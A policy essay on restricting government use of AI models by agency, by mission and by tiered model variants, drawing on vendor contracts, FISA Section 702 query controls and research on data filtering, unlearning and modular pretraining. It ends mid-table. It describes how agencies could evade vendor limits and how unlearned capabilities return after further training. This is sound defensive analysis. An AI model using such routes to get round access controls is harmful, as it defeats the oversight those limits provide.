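In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call, drawing on leaked finance ministry documents, reported that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their standard terms of service, and that they face penalties if they do. Officials reportedly wanted this protection because they expected employees or shareholders to pressure the companies. Microsoft had also bid for the contract, and sources told the Guardian that refusing some of Israel's demands had hurt its bid.

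Google has disputed part of this account. It says the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Both accounts could be true if the ministries have promised to follow the terms but Google has given up its power to cut them off for breaking them.

A clause of this kind rules out agency limits. If Velmark signed one, the vendor could not withdraw flaw-finding from the border police without breaching its contract with the tax office. A government has a respectable reason to want such a clause, since hospitals and courts shouldn't lose their computers because a company dislikes what the army is doing. But an agency limit would let the company restrict the army without affecting the hospitals. Because the clause forbids selective refusals, a vendor that objects to one agency has no lawful response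 except leaving the whole contract, and perhaps not even that.

### Everyone on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, takes the opposite approach by giving payroll clerks and submarine officers the same tools. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini and is meant for the department's whole workforce of about three million soldiers and civilians. By the end of August 2026, it had 1.7 million users, more than half of that workforce, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

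Flat access is easier to defend than it sounds, because the tools are modest. Most of the department's work is paperwork in areas like personnel, supplies and contracting, and almost everybody needs to draft and summarise. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect the models to other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. However, a Pentagon team was teaching sailors to build agents in July, so some users may have more capabilities than others. Flat access would be reckless for a more capable model like Mythos.

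The ceiling also has a drawback. The same official paid for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes with it at home replaced four hours on government systems. When limits are tighter than necessary, people are tempted to take their work elsewhere, where the agency has no logs.

OpenAI's September agreement with GSA extends flat access further. A city library and a city police force are equally eligible for free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and for half-price usage. The pricing gives no one a reason to consider whether the two should get the same capabilities.

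GenAI.mil also raises a question about OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. The NSA's civilian staff are Pentagon employees, and ChatGPT is now on a platform for all Pentagon employees. If the promise of 2 March covers every OpenAI service, GenAI.mil should identify NSA staff and block their access to ChatGPT. If it covers only the classified agreement, an NSA analyst may use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing a leave request. The second reading is harmless enough, but it doesn't fit the promise's wording, which refers to "our services".

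### Three meanings of "works for"

The rule at the start of this section depends on agency(u), the agency a user works for. That can mean the body that employs her, the body she is assigned to at the moment, or the body that will receive her answer. For most officials these are the same. Suppose a vendor admits US Cyber Command, the military command that fights in computer networks, but excludes the NSA. Then the three readings lead to different decisions:

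| User | By employer | By current assignment | By who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst on loan to Cyber Command, doing the command's work | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Cyber Command analyst on loan to the NSA, doing the NSA's work | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Contractor who works for both | No answer | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Cyber Command analyst running a search that the NSA asked for | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
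| The officer in charge of both | No answer | Depends on the role | No answer |

The last row describes a real case. Since Cyber Command began work in 2010, each of its commanders has also led the NSA. The two organisations share a headquarters site in Maryland but act under different legal powers, the NSA to gather intelligence and Cyber Command to conduct military operations. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command for "AI platform training" was active on the day OpenAI announced the NSA's exclusion. Poulson also notes that Paul Nakasone, a former head of both organisations, sits on OpenAI's board.

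The contract doesn't show that OpenAI broke its word. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, and training people to use a platform is very different from spying with it. But an agency limit restricts the staff of two linked organisations much more than the person who leads both. The commander can legitimately read whatever his Cyber Command staff produce with an OpenAI model, and he can't forget it when he turns to his NSA work. He can also give a job to whichever staff have the tool. Software could make him choose a role when he logs in, as cloud systems do, but that wouldn't limit the orders he gives.

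Government agencies often lend staff to one another. If access depends on a person's employer, an NSA analyst who spends a year at Cyber Command can't use a tool that everyone around her is using. If it depends on the assignment, the NSA could lend the command ten analysts, have them use the tool to answer the NSA's own questions, and take them back with what they learned. The assignment is still the better test because it is closer to the work, but it needs an end date and a rule about what returning staff may bring back.

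Vendors also lend engineers to government customers. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA in June 2026 to adapt Mythos for intelligence use, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Intercept found that OpenAI's February amendment allows its engineers to deploy to combatant commands. Such engineers could be seen as working for either the vendor or the agency. They may be the vendor's only employees who can see how an agency uses the model, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling the vendor much about it.

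**Shared contractors.** A contractor's employer doesn't determine which capabilities she should have. Suppose a Velmark firm sends the same engineer to the cyber defence agency on Monday and to the border police on Tuesday. She should have flaw-finding on Monday but not on Tuesday. The firm could keep a separate workspace for each customer, with its own login and records, but only she would know whether she had opened the right one. Hegseth took a much blunter approach to contractors when he directed military suppliers to stop doing business with Anthropic. A firm that served both the Pentagon and the Energy Department would have had to give up Claude even for work that the Energy Department wanted it to do. The California court struck the directive down in August, FedScoop reports.

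For contractors, then, a vendor has to record which agency each task is for. If it records the agency only once, when it opens the firm's account, it in effect gives access to all of the firm's customers.

**Reorganisations.** Agencies also split, merge and trade programmes. In June 2026 a push to create a Cyber Force, a new branch of the armed forces, narrowly failed in the Senate, Defense One reported. Had it succeeded, units from several services might have moved into a body that was on no vendor's list. Programmes also move without a vote in Congress. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse images and suggest targets, began in the Pentagon's own offices, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of it in 2023. Under a rule like OpenAI's, work that a vendor permitted before such a transfer would be prohibited afterwards, even if the same people were doing it.

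A government could also get a forbidden capability for its spy service by moving a few dozen analysts into a permitted agency and renaming their unit. A list should therefore name units and describe their functions, and a transfer should suspend access until somebody has reviewed the move. An automatic suspension might interrupt urgent work, so the old permission could continue for perhaps 30 days.

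**Passing on the answer.** An agency limit restricts who can query the model, but those users can still share its answers with other agencies. Sometimes that sharing is intended. In June the White House considered having CISA use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). The other agencies would learn about their weaknesses without getting the model, just as Velmark's tax office would from its cyber defence agency. One skilled team would hold the dangerous tool, and the vendor would have one customer to monitor instead of dozens.

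The same arrangement can let an agency get around the limit. Velmark's foreign-intelligence service may not target residents, so a vendor might refuse to let it analyse bulk data about them. The border police have residents' travel histories and a licence to search them. If the service sends the border police a list of names and asks for every trip those people have taken, it will have the answer within hours, and the vendor will see only a border officer using a permitted tool on border police records.

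The vendor could require customers not to run requests for excluded agencies. That would give the wrong result in the tax office's case unless the contract also allowed defensive reports, and somebody would then have to decide which reports were defensive. Originator control is a partial remedy, in which the vendor or the ministry could require the agency to mark certain answers so that nobody passes them on without permission. The border police would still have to explain why they ran the search, but a list of permitted agencies gives nobody a reason to ask them.

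## Drawing the line by mission

A mission limit makes access depend on the purpose of the work, so the border police would have to explain why they searched for the names on the spy service's list. For a request r and a capability c, the rule is:

allow(r, c) exactly when purpose(r) ∈ M(c)

M(c) is the list of purposes for which capability c is available. Under this rule, an analyst at any agency may look for flaws in a hospital's software to protect the hospital, but not in a newspaper's software to read its reporters' notes. A mission limit is closer to least privilege than an agency limit, because the access people need depends on their task. It is also much harder to apply, because payroll records show who works for an agency but no comparable record shows why someone typed a question.

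### Purposes as labels

Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, mostly to protect privacy in databases. A company's promise to use customers' addresses only for billing limits what the data is used for, not which clerk may open which file. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) therefore proposed purpose-based access control in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. Each item of data carries a label listing its intended purposes, each request includes an access purpose, and the software compares the two. A later version, *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems* (2008), lets an item have several permitted purposes and some forbidden ones.

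Purposes usually form a hierarchy, with broad ones divided into narrower ones. The check for a data item d and an access purpose p is then:

allow exactly when p ∈ A(d) and branch(p) ∩ F(d) = ∅

A(d) is the set of allowed purposes and F(d) is the set of forbidden ones. Each set includes all the narrower purposes beneath its members. The branch of a purpose p is p and everything beneath it.

Suppose Velmark's travel records are available for border control, which covers catching smugglers, spotting stolen passports and deporting people, but parliament has forbidden their use for deportation. An officer who gives catching smugglers as his purpose gets the records. An officer who gives deportation is refused, and so is a tax inspector, because tax collection was never an approved purpose. An officer who gives only "border control" is also refused until he names a more specific purpose, because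 border control includes deportation.

*A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds a third category for purposes that are allowed only under certain conditions. This could let researchers use medical records with the names removed.

All of this depends on knowing the purpose of access, which the user usually declares. Some systems infer it from the user's job instead. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) criticises this because it gives weak protection against people who claim a false purpose. Inferring purpose from the job also turns a mission limit back into a role limit. Kabir and colleagues check the declared purpose against attributes of the user and the situation. Their check would catch a doctor who claims to be treating a patient in a hospital where she doesn't work,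 but not one who works on the right ward and looks up a neighbour out of curiosity.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) distinguishes between checking whether the user may act for the stated purpose and checking whether that purpose can be achieved. Software can do the first check fairly easily, but the second requires some idea of what the purpose involves. In its survey of the field, *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes one approach, which is to treat a purpose as a business process with known steps. A benefit claim, for instance, starts with an application and ends with a decision letter. If an official summarises someone's records "for a benefit claim" and there is no application, the stated purpose is false or mistaken.

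An auditor can use the same reasoning afterwards, but it is more useful for proving a violation than for confirming compliance. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) gives the example of a physician who opened a patient's record. The auditor knows that the physician broke the rules if the access could not have served treatment, billing or any other permitted purpose, but access that could have served one of them may still have been for something else.

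### Four agencies and one collection

The best-documented test of mission limits is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the US Congress added in 2008. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. Since the collection also contains Americans' messages, the most disputed question is when officials may search it for a particular American.

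The system limits access to this material by both agency and mission. Four agencies receive it before anyone has removed Americans' details: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. Each has its own rules and can search only its own holdings, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI receives material only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025. NSA lawyers must approve any search term that identifies an American before anyone uses it on message content. Until 2024, only the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

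Adding a purpose takes some effort. In 2024 Congress extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international drug trade. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that reviews the rules each year, at first refused the government's application to collect for that purpose because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended application in April 2025, and only the NSA and CIA may obtain the drug-related material for their own analysis.

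Under the FBI's rules, a search is lawful only if the person searching is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and words the search so that it doesn't bring up much else. The first requirement is purely a limit on mission. The other two make the searcher support the stated purpose with something an auditor can examine.

### What the court found

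The rules did not work well for years. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's repeated improper searches made its procedures, as applied, inconsistent with both the law and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. In 2019 the FBI began requiring users to give a reason, which they could pick from a drop-down list, before reading the results of any search about an American.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists further searches from this period that lacked the required factual basis. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They searched the donors' names in "batch jobs", in which one user runs many searches under a single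 justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu met the requirement for a written statement of facts. Since 2018 the FBI had also needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The bureau had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. When the department said the FBI had made no crime-only searches about Americans in three months, the court replied that the claim "strains credulity".

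### The change of default

Many improper searches were accidents. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the software included Section 702 material unless they remembered to exclude it. The FBI had designed it that way so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack. In June and August 2021, on instructions from the Justice Department's leadership, the FBI changed its two main search systems to leave out Section 702 material unless the user chose to include it.

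The official counts fell sharply. The figures below count search terms, and one person may account for ten of them. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November. The totals before 2022 are ODNI figures taken from an encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The 119,383 figure is from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the later ones are from ODNI's 2026 report.

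| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | Other changes that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; typed reasons replace the menu |
| 2022 | About 204,000, or 119,383 without duplicates | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists; new training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches; lawyers approve every batch |
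| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval of nearly every search about an American and bans most crime-only searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The two figures for 2022 cover the same twelve months. The FBI started removing repeated search terms that year, so comparing 3.4 million with 119,383 exaggerates the fall. The 94% drop from 3.4 million to 204,000 doesn't have this problem, but batch jobs distort it. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans, so a few large batches can inflate a year's total. The FBI began restricting large batches the same month it first changed the default.

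The court nevertheless attributed nearly all of the early decline to the new default setting. In April 2022 it compared three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021 and called the setting the "only apparent explanation". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed that the setting had a major effect, but did not try to measure each reform separately because so many had come within a few years.

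Changing the default mostly stopped accidental searches, but an agent determined to look up a campaign donor could still tick the box. Better judgement about purpose had to come from other measures, probably the typed explanations, training and lawyers' approval. Among the searches that Justice Department reviewers examined, the share that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The change in default must account for some of that improvement too, since accidental searches rarely have facts to justify them.

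Written rules alone have a poor record here. The FBI never used the 2018 court-order procedure, and the menu of reasons let people comply without thinking. Rules have worked better since the software began blocking any search about an American until the user types a factual reason and enters the approving official's name. The department reviewed 9,089 such searches from the year after April 2024 and found that 68 failed the legal test. Of those, 37 were typing errors, and only 18 were searches the user lacked enough facts to justify.

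Users must also tell the software whether they want only evidence of a crime, and it blocks the search if they say yes. This stops honest mistakes, but an agent who says he wants foreign intelligence gets past this check. Many investigations have both purposes, since terrorism is a crime as well as a national security threat. The ban covers only searches made solely for evidence of a crime, so an agent with both purposes can pass the check without lying.

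### Searches that nobody counted

The recent totals are minimums. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned of an FBI filtering tool whose searches about Americans were not counted, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that users could pick a case file from a menu and review the communications of people in contact with a target. This let them find Americans' messages without giving a reason or getting approval.

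The FBI stopped using that tool, but in March 2026 the court reportedly found another like it. The Brennan Center (2026) therefore argues that nobody knows the true totals for 2024 and 2025, or how much abuse there was. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the court, in an opinion that was still secret at the time, told agencies to re-engineer their filters to follow the rules on searches about Americans. The fall to a few thousand searches is probably real, because lawyers' approval makes each one slower, but its exact size is uncertain.

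An AI model could create the same gap. If an analyst asks a model to read a target's messages and describe everyone he talks to, she may learn about several Americans without typing any of their names. A rule that applies only to search terms wouldn't cover this, so the mission limit has to apply to anything that picks out a person, whether or not it is labeled a search term.

Tighter limits may also discourage or delay necessary searches. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very concerned that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and might miss a threat. Some requests for the most sensitive searches waited weeks or months for approval. But one mid-sized field office had required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those about foreigners. Its staff did not find the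 work unreasonable.

Congress let Section 702, the law behind all this, expire. Its automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026, but court orders already in force continue until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can therefore go on until 17 March 2027. In November, some senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching for an American. A judge would then assess the purpose before the search, instead of auditors months later. If Congress does nothing, the government will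 generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing orders end.

### Vendors' mission limits

Anthropic has written mission limits into its contracts. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's general usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allow these agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking or identifying covert influence and sabotage campaigns. An agency must be selected by Anthropic and have a permitted purpose.

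Anthropic can add more exceptions under a clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, that allows contracts to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, objects that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted. By contrast, the government publishes the procedures for Section 702, though often months late and with parts blacked out.

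The list of purposes has grown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a human involved. Until then, these customers had used Claude only for tasks like analysing threats. The looser policy for the Pentagon allowed such operations by January 2026. The company made that decision itself, without review by anything like the court that sent back the drug-trade application.

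Anthropic kept domestic surveillance off the list. Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* reported in September 2025 that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Anthropic's policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude, because those agencies carry out surveillance. Officials complained to Semafor that the terms were vague and that Anthropic might be enforcing them according to its politics.

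The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* notes that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" precisely. An FBI agent who asks Claude to summarise a suspect's phone records, obtained by court order, is both investigating a crime and monitoring an American. Without a precise definition, the agent can't tell in advance whether the policy allows the request. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may permit any legal monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. That wording is easier for an agency to apply, but it leaves the law to determine which purposes are allowed.

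The FBI's rules on Section 702 were backed by a court, full-time reviewers and a legal definition of foreign intelligence, and they still failed for several years. A vendor's mission limit usually has none of these, and on a classified network the vendor can't even read the requests, so its wording alone is unlikely to do better. The off-by-default setting is easier to copy, because software can keep a dangerous function switched off without any information about the user's purpose. Velmark's vendor could switch off bulk-data analysis at the start of each session and require an officer to open a numbered case before turning it on.

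### Identical requests

Mission limits matter most when two people could send the model the same words for different reasons. Velmark would probably permit each request below for one purpose but might forbid it for another.

| Request | One purpose | Another purpose | Evidence that would differ | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in this patient-records program and write code that proves it | Repair | Breaking in | The hospital's consent; a report to the program's maker; where the code ran | Hospital, maker, agency |
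| Summarise everything we hold on this woman | Deciding her benefit claim | Putting her on a watch list | Her application; who received the summary | Benefits office, the woman, watch-list office |
| List the phones near the main square on Saturday evening | Finding witnesses to a stabbing | Identifying protesters | A crime report from before the request; whom officers contacted | Police, courts |

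The vendor has almost none of this evidence. It may have the request, the account and whatever the user says about the purpose. A better classifier wouldn't help much with the first pair, because the two requests are identical, though it might flag a user who claims to be making repairs and then asks how to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on prohibited attacks on computers and networks, but a list of prohibited activities can't distinguish identical requests either.

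For that pair, the most useful evidence before the work starts is the hospital's consent, which Velmark's digital ministry could confirm. But even with consent, the cyber defence agency may intend to repair the flaw and also report it to the foreign-intelligence service, which would like to use it in other countries where hospitals run the same program. This would become clear only later. If the program's maker has heard nothing about the flaw after three months, an inspector has good reason to ask what the agency did with it.

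The benefit claim is easier to check because the woman knows whether she applied. The benefits office could message her whenever an official summarises her file, and she would notice if she had made no claim. This check costs little and doesn't depend on the official's honesty. It can't work for a watch list because the government won't want to warn a suspect, so an independent official must be able to see the case file and refuse the request.

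Honest purposes can change as well. Suppose an official summarises the woman's file for a real claim and a colleague later copies the summary to the watch-list office. Most purpose-based systems protect data sitting in a database, as *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) points out, and have less to offer once it starts moving between systems. One remedy is to label the summary as well. Its permitted purposes should be those that all its sources share:

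P(summary) = P(source 1) ∩ P(source 2) ∩ …

If a person's tax record may be used for tax and benefits, and her medical record for treatment and benefits, a summary that draws on both may be used only for benefits. Combining sources reduces the number of permitted uses, whereas with secrecy labels it adds compartments. In both cases, the result is more restricted than any single source.

The phone list shows that a declared purpose may offer little protection. Police investigating a stabbing near a protest have a good reason to ask who was there, but the list will include hundreds of protesters. The crime report supports the request but doesn't show what officers will do with the other names. A judge could order them to delete those names within a month and have an inspector check, but only if the judge knew about the search. In the United States, Justice Department reviewers discovered the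 improper searches about protesters because the FBI's systems kept records that outsiders could read. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement raises the same problem, because evidence of the customer's intentions is mainly in the customer's own files.

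## Different model versions for different tiers

Even when a vendor can't tell why someone made a request, it can choose which model answers it. A model variant is a version whose weights the vendor has changed to alter its refusals, knowledge or abilities. If Velmark's border police have a variant that can't write a program for breaking into phones, the vendor doesn't need to work out what an officer intends to do with a seized phone.

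A vendor can change what a model is willing to do or what it is able to do. Most refusals are a matter of willingness. The model has learned, for example, how to write an attack program and also to decline such requests, so anyone who can retrain its weights may be able to recover the skill. A model that never learned the subject has much less to recover, so a limit on ability should be much harder to undo. The two limits may look alike to an agency, since both leave it without a useful answer. The publicly known government variants mainly change willingness.

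### Models that refuse less

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four improvements over the ordinary Claude. The models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, handle more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Only the first concerns willingness rather than ability. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company had custom-built the models for these customers.

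Claude Gov refuses less often because analysts who read secret documents all day need a model that will work with them. Caution is a sensible default for other models, since most people who paste a secret document into a chatbot shouldn't have it. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but that doesn't show outsiders which requests the government version accepts and the ordinary one refuses. Some of what is known, such as that it helps more readily with offensive cyber operations, became public only because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

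A product with a government name isn't necessarily a variant in this sense. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls the versions on GenAI.mil custom variants, but the main difference it describes is that military data is kept separate from the consumer systems, which a vendor can do without changing the model's weights.

In September 2026 The Intercept published a Pentagon contract document under which OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon didn't want refused.

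OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording reached the final contract. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a version with the same number, P00003. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

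The signed text would settle the matter, but neither side had published it when The Intercept reported the dispute. The disputed document is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what it got. Both denials concern the phrase and leave open whether the models exist. The 27 February agreement still has a heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. So OpenAI is probably adapting models for national security on terms the public can't read.

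Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase "minimal refusal rates" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also come from a customer tired of pointless refusals, like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had from Claude. A single refusal rate can't distinguish these two aims. Suppose Velmark's foreign-intelligence service tests two models on 1,000 requests, of which 900 are lawful and 100 would target the country's own residents. Model A refuses 20 of the lawful requests and 95 of the unlawful ones, a refusal rate of 11.5%. Model B refuses nothing. A requirement for minimal refusal rates would favour model B, although model A did nearly all the lawful work. A contract should state separate refusal rates for permitted and prohibited work.

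Claude Gov and the model in the disputed clause both loosen limits for a trusted tier, so the ordinary model is the restricted one. That is a reasonable default, because an agency that nobody has assessed gets the stricter version. But the ordinary model still has the restricted capabilities, and only its training to refuse separates the tiers.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A more thorough method is to remove the subject before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, in four steps:

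1. **List the warning signs.** They collected 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and had a language model pick out the key terms.
2. **Search everything.** A program looked for those terms in every training document. More than 90% of the documents contained too few to raise concern and stayed in.
3. **Check the flagged documents.** A small classifier, which had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, judged whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted topics. The strictest version skipped this step and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.
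4. **Train from scratch.** The new model learned only from what remained.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects in the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as other safeguards withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards.

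However, these models had little knowledge of weapons or hacking to lose. The team stopped training once its models could correctly answer about half the questions on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to those subjects. Even that score overstates their knowledge, because always picking the longest answer on the biology part scores 46%. The researchers therefore also used harder versions of the test that left out questions models could guess.

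Removing whole documents also wastes good material, because a useful biology article may contain one worrying paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

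The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a vendor can limit a model's abilities and also train it to refuse requests.

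Filtering is impractical for tiers because each combination of subjects needs its own model. With four subjects that could each be included or excluded, a vendor would have to train 2⁴ = 16 models from scratch. It might train one filtered model for a public release, but it is unlikely to train 16 to give Velmark's agencies different grants.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. The vendor adjusts the weights until the model answers badly on the unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. Researchers have proposed many methods, and the results often look good at first. By 2024, however, studies had found that further training could restore the missing knowledge, even when the new material was unrelated to it.

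This is still true of current models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on three models with freely available weights. One older method left all three unable to solve a single school maths problem. A better method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when it reads hazardous text and is designed to leave its other signals unchanged. RMU cut Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%; guessing would score 25%. The team then gave the model ordinary further training that left out the life sciences, and its score rose to 78.3%.

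An agency could accidentally restore skills the vendor had removed from its model. If Velmark's tax office trains its model further on tax rulings, those skills may return, and nobody at the office would have a reason to check.

### Putting knowledge in removable parts

In other recent experiments, researchers concentrated what a model learned about a subject in one part of the network so they could remove it cleanly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved part of it for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For articles clearly about something else, they switched that part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Articles with uncertain labels could change the whole model. After training, they set the parameters in the reserved part to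 zero.

This slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, but the model then needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with an ordinary one, compared with 13 million after RMU and 92 million with the strictest data filtering. The method is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is, because a part of the network that already specialises in a subject tends to absorb unlabelled text on it too. In a smaller experiment, about 3% of the network was enough to hold most of what a model learned from Spanish stories.

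Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part for good, whereas a vendor with several tiers would want to switch such parts on and off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model for this purpose and cite Saltzer and Schroeder's rule as a reason for it. The team, from the company AE Studio and from Anthropic, gave each layer of the network a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

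output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the customer may use that subject and 0 if not. During training, text on a sensitive subject always changes its own module and only sometimes the core. The vendor trains one model and sets the switches separately for each customer.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for an organisation's private code. Roland and colleagues compared five versions, one with the core alone and four with a single module each. All five came from one training run, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. They closely matched separately filtered models in performance. Switching on all four modules didn't make the model worse at any subject, so one run could supply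 all 16 combinations. A rival design that attaches small add-ons to a frozen core did about as well with one subject at a time but got worse with several.

The team measures skill by how far through its training an ordinary model would be equally good. When half the training data had no labels, the switchable model scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were off, matching an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtered models scored 0.85. The 0.60 may understate how much subject knowledge was removed, because most of a small model's progress on virology papers probably comes from learning to read English. The removal became more complete as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters.

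This evidence has three gaps. The team measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could complete a dangerous task. It didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its retraining test used about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study.

Jin and colleagues' own method comes closer to commercial practice, because it works on a model that someone has already trained. Many current models have hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team measured how often the router chose each expert i on hazardous text and on ordinary text, and took the difference:

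dᵢ = (frequency on hazardous text) − (frequency on ordinary text)

An expert that the router picks for 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of ordinary ones has a difference of 7 points. Another expert, picked for 20% and 19%, is used more often but has a difference of only 1 point, so it is probably a generalist. The team copied the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text could change only the copies and ordinary text only the original experts, while the router learned to send hazardous text to the copies. To make the public version, the team removes the copies and then applies a light round of RMU. Authorised customers get a version with the copies restored.

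The table shows percentage scores on the WMDP questions. The last two columns show scores after the same amount of ordinary further training.

| Subject and model | Original | Copies removed | Copies removed, after further training | RMU alone, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
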